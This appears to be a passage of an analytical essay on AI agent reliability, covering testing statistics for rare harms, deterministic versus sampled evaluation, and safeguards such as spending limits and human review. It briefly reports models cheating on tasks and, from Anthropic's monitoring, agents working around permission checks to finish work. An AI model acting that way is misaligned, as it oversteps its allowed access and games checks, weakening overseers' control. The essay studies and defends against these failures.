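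Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can threaten the system it works on just by behaving inconsistently, even without an attacker or a wrong goal. Its example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two.

Consistency alone would not fix this agent. If the airline's rules call for a denial, an agent that always made its more common choice would wrongly pay all five refunds. The researchers also cite New York City's chatbot, which in 2024 gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question. Giving all ten the same incorrect answer would not have made it more useful. Their other legal example is a ruling that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, a responsibility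 that doesn't depend on whether the answers vary.

Besides repeating runs, they recommend that evaluators reword instructions, change data formats and make tools fail on purpose. Evaluators should also compare an agent's stated confidence with its results, and record how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. Before release, a company should set minimum scores that suit the intended use, and test again after each update. Human review and ways to undo actions would limit the harm from remaining failures.

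These measures cover most of the causes in the table but are weakest on wrong goals. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, that they use "safety" to mean limited harm when an agent fails, not broader concerns such as alignment. Their checks would expose a wrong goal if it led the agent to break one of the listed rules, but might otherwise miss it.

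The second submission, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), concerns a draft NIST guide to benchmark testing. The researchers ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how results vary on each task. Developers can debug specific tasks if an agent always fails the same ones, but an agent that fails different tasks each time needs broader improvements.

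This would be better than reporting a single average, but with only a few runs, an agent that can sometimes do a task may fail every time, and the failure would look systematic. Mixed results aren't enough to identify a cause either, because a vague instruction or an occasional decision to cheat also produces them.

The blog post also suggests that agents could explore different strategies during development and then follow one plan once deployed. The desktop experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give this idea mixed support, since plans based on earlier runs made only two of the three models more reliable.

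### Did the explanation influence these choices?

Annex 22 provides the most direct evidence that the explanation affected the choice of safety measures, because its text presents the exclusion of language models as a consequence of requiring identical outputs. The drafters may also have had reasons they didn't write down, such as the difficulty of explaining a language model's decisions.

The evidence from Salesforce is weaker. Its executives gave randomness as one of several reasons, and they were promoting a product that offers more control. The Princeton researchers treat inconsistency as a major threat, but most of their proposals would make sense whatever the cause of the inconsistency.

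Other demands for repeatable output are consistent with the randomness explanation but don't necessarily result from it. The aviation standard DO-178C, which the Princeton researchers cite, requires flight software to behave deterministically. It was written for conventional software, so beliefs about token sampling can't have influenced it.

There is little evidence that the explanation itself changes decisions, because neither Annex 22 nor the Salesforce statements show what the organisation would have done if it had blamed something else. A direct test would be to give several teams the same records of an agent's failures with different explanations attached, then compare the safety measures they choose.

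### How many tests a rare harm needs

The suspected cause also affects how people test. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 1,000 runs on average. The chance that 100 test runs all miss it is 0.999^100, or 90%. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

An agent that takes a harmful action on about one request in 1,000 could pass all 100 tests and then take about ten harmful actions on its first day of handling 10,000 requests. Passing 100 tests shows only that the rate of harmful actions is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

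An average of one harmful action per 1,000 runs can arise in different ways. Every input might carry a 0.1% chance of harm on each run, as it would if unlucky sampling caused the harm. Or one input in 1,000 might cause harm every time while the rest are safe, as with a systematic error. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one harmful action in 3,000 test runs if testers pick the inputs at random from ordinary use.

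| How testers use 3,000 runs | Every input has a 0.1% chance of harm | One input in 1,000 always causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| One input, 3,000 times | 95% | 0.1% |
| 300 inputs, 10 times each | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 inputs, once each | 95% | 95% |

Testers who assume that failures are random might repeat a small set of inputs thousands of times and miss a systematic error. Using a new input for every run works at least as well, whether failures are random or systematic. Repeating an input is useful after a run goes wrong, because it shows whether the harm recurs.

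The test inputs also have to resemble those the agent will receive in use. If the harmful input is a type of document that no tester thought to include, testing even 3,000 different inputs won't reveal it. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and can exploit a systematic error repeatedly after finding it.

Systematic errors can also affect every copy of a model at once. If 10,000 copies of an agent each do one task a day, and each task has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, about 10 tasks fail per day, and the number rarely exceeds 20. If the agent instead fails only when a supplier changes the format of its invoices, which happens on one day in 1,000, the long-run average is the same, but all 10,000 tasks fail on that day. Staff who can repair 50 failed tasks a day could easily handle the random failures, but not 10,000 at once. Having a second copy of the agent repeat each task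 wouldn't help on that day, because it would fail too.

### Does deterministic testing hide harm?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model with greedy decoding makes it look safer than it is. If a prompt has a probability q of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output in k samples is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is the pass@k formula applied to harm. If q is 1%, 16 samples give a 15% chance. A greedy test produces only one output, so if that output is harmless, the measured risk for the prompt is zero.

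They compared how often seven open models produced harmful outputs on prompts designed to elicit them. The table shows four of the models, and its last column is a new calculation. Harm in at least one of eight samples is at most eight times as likely as harm in a single sample, so the single-sample rate must be at least an eighth of the eight-sample rate.

| Model | Greedy output harmful | Any of eight samples harmful | Lowest possible rate for one sample |
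|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% | 6.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 3.5% |

The 3% and 28% figures may not be measurements. The paper describes tests on real models, but the caption to the results refers to "our simulations". The paper also reports a high greedy risk for DeepSeek-R1-Distill in one passage and almost none in another. The figures illustrate the argument, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is.

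Even if the figures are accurate, the comparison changes two things at once, turning on sampling and allowing eight attempts instead of one. A single sample from the Llama model could be harmful on as few as 4% of prompts, below its greedy rate of 6%. Comparing one greedy output with one sampled output would isolate the effect of sampling.

Joshi and colleagues also conclude that greedy tests miss a larger share of the risk in more capable models. The missed share rises from 20% for Phi-2 to 89% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. But in each of the five models with the lowest greedy failure rates, 25% to 27% of all prompts looked safe under greedy decoding and produced harm under sampling. For these models, the missed share rises because greedy decoding produces fewer failures, while the number of missed failures stays about the same.

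Greedy tests can overstate risk too, as with the larger of Khalifa and colleagues' cheating models, which cheated more often without sampling.

The argument is right that tests should match how people will use the model. If the deployed model samples its outputs and users can ask for another answer, testers should draw many samples. If the deployed model really is deterministic, a harmful output that appears only under sampling won't occur for that exact prompt, though a small change in wording might produce it.

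Testers can also have both variety and reproducibility. With batch-invariant kernels and a recorded seed for each run, they can draw 3,000 different outputs and later reproduce any harmful one exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is essential for some work, such as checking that a software update hasn't broken anything or reconstructing a past failure.

### What blaming randomness gets right

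People who expect an agent's failures to vary between runs don't take one success as proof that a fix worked. Suppose an agent fails a task 30% of the time, and a developer changes its prompt after a failure. If the change does nothing, the next run still has a 70% chance of success, so a developer who believes the failure was deterministic may wrongly conclude that the change fixed it. Nine successes in a row are stronger evidence, because they would happen only 4% of the time without an improvement.

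Expecting random failures also encourages people to add redundant checks. If two independent checks each miss a bad payment once in 1,000 times, both miss it once in a million times. The benefit shrinks quickly when the checks share weaknesses. If one miss in twenty has a cause that affects both checks, they fail together about once in 20,000 times, which is still twenty times less often than a single check would.

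A company can adopt these habits while it is still looking for the cause of the failures. The repeated runs they produce can also show that the explanation is wrong, for example if an agent fails the same tasks every time. The explanation does more harm when a company attributes every failure to the randomness of language models, because the company then has little reason to look for a missing software component or a faulty reward.

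### Measures that help whatever the cause

Limited permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, regardless of why it fails. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and can pay at most $100 each time. If one refund in 1,000 goes wrong at random, the company loses at most $1,000 a month. But if a systematic error affects every refund, it could lose $1 million. A limit on each payment is enough for random errors, but the company also needs a limit on the total in case the errors are systematic. A daily limit of $15,000 would cap the loss at that amount before someone has to look into it.

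The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a model can ignore or misread an instruction not to pay more than $100. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's agents, it found rare cases in which a model worked around permission checks to finish a task.

Being able to reverse an action helps if someone notices the mistake in time. A company can hold refunds for a day before paying them, or save a copy of a database before an agent changes it. Researchers at Princeton University consider such mechanisms especially important when agents act without human review. But these mechanisms can't make a leaked password secret again or make a customer forget bad advice.

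Outside checks compare the agent's work with something the agent doesn't control, such as a bank record, a protected set of tests or a person's judgement. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a reviewer catches 99% of its errors, one result in 1,000 contains an error the reviewer missed. That is the low end of the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability that the Princeton researchers think autonomous agents will need in critical infrastructure. But the reviewer would have to check every result and almost never miss an error.

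People are often worse at this than the calculation assumes. Drapeau notes that they tend to trust automated output, and recommends testing whether reviewers can find specific faults, such as an invented reference or a changed fact, under realistic time pressure. Under the draft of Annex 22, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision has to monitor that person's performance as it would in any other manual process.

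Reviews also have to take place. Drapeau describes a warning letter the FDA sent in April 2026 about a drug maker's use of AI. The company had put AI-generated specifications and production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit. That failing would have been the same if the AI had produced identical documents every time.

### An agent that recommended competitors

Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how the company's service agent failed in two opposite ways. The company first gave it a broad instruction to be helpful, and it began recommending competitors' software to Salesforce's customers. Staff then added the strict rule "Never mention another company's product," and the agent became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Finally, staff told it to act in the customer's best interest while maintaining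 its identity as a Salesforce employee. Salesforce reports that the agent could then help with such connections without promoting competitors.

Unclear instructions are the explanation that best fits Salesforce's account. Recommending a competitor's product can be a reasonable way to help a customer, and the original instruction, as Salesforce describes it, didn't rule that out. Changing the instruction changed the behaviour, and Salesforce mentions no change to the model's sampling. Nothing in the account suggests that training had taught the model a wrong goal.

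Sampling may have affected which customers received the unwanted recommendations. Lowering the temperature would have made the recommendations rarer if they were an unlikely reply and more common if they were the most likely one. Batch-invariant kernels would only have made each reply repeatable.

The strict rule replaced an occasional failure with a predictable one. The staff would probably have found the problem before customers did if they had tested the rule on varied questions, including some about connecting other products. Repeating a question about Salesforce's own products would never have exposed it.

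The final instruction still allows some failures. A competitor's product may be the best choice for a customer, and the agent has to choose between the customer's interest and its role as a Salesforce employee. It might choose differently from one run to the next, which would look like randomness even though the cause is a conflict in the instruction. An outside check could hold recommendations of competitors for human review. It would have to distinguish a recommendation from ordinary technical help that mentions a competitor, because a filter that blocked every competitor's name would bring back the strict rule.

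Salesforce's account includes no date, failure rates or repeated runs, and it appears in an article that promotes deterministic controls for agents. A stronger test would ask the agent 100 varied customer questions, ten times each, under each of the three instructions, for 3,000 runs. Counting how often the agent recommended competitors and how often it refused to help with other products would show whether the last instruction fixed the problem or only replaced one kind of failure with the other.
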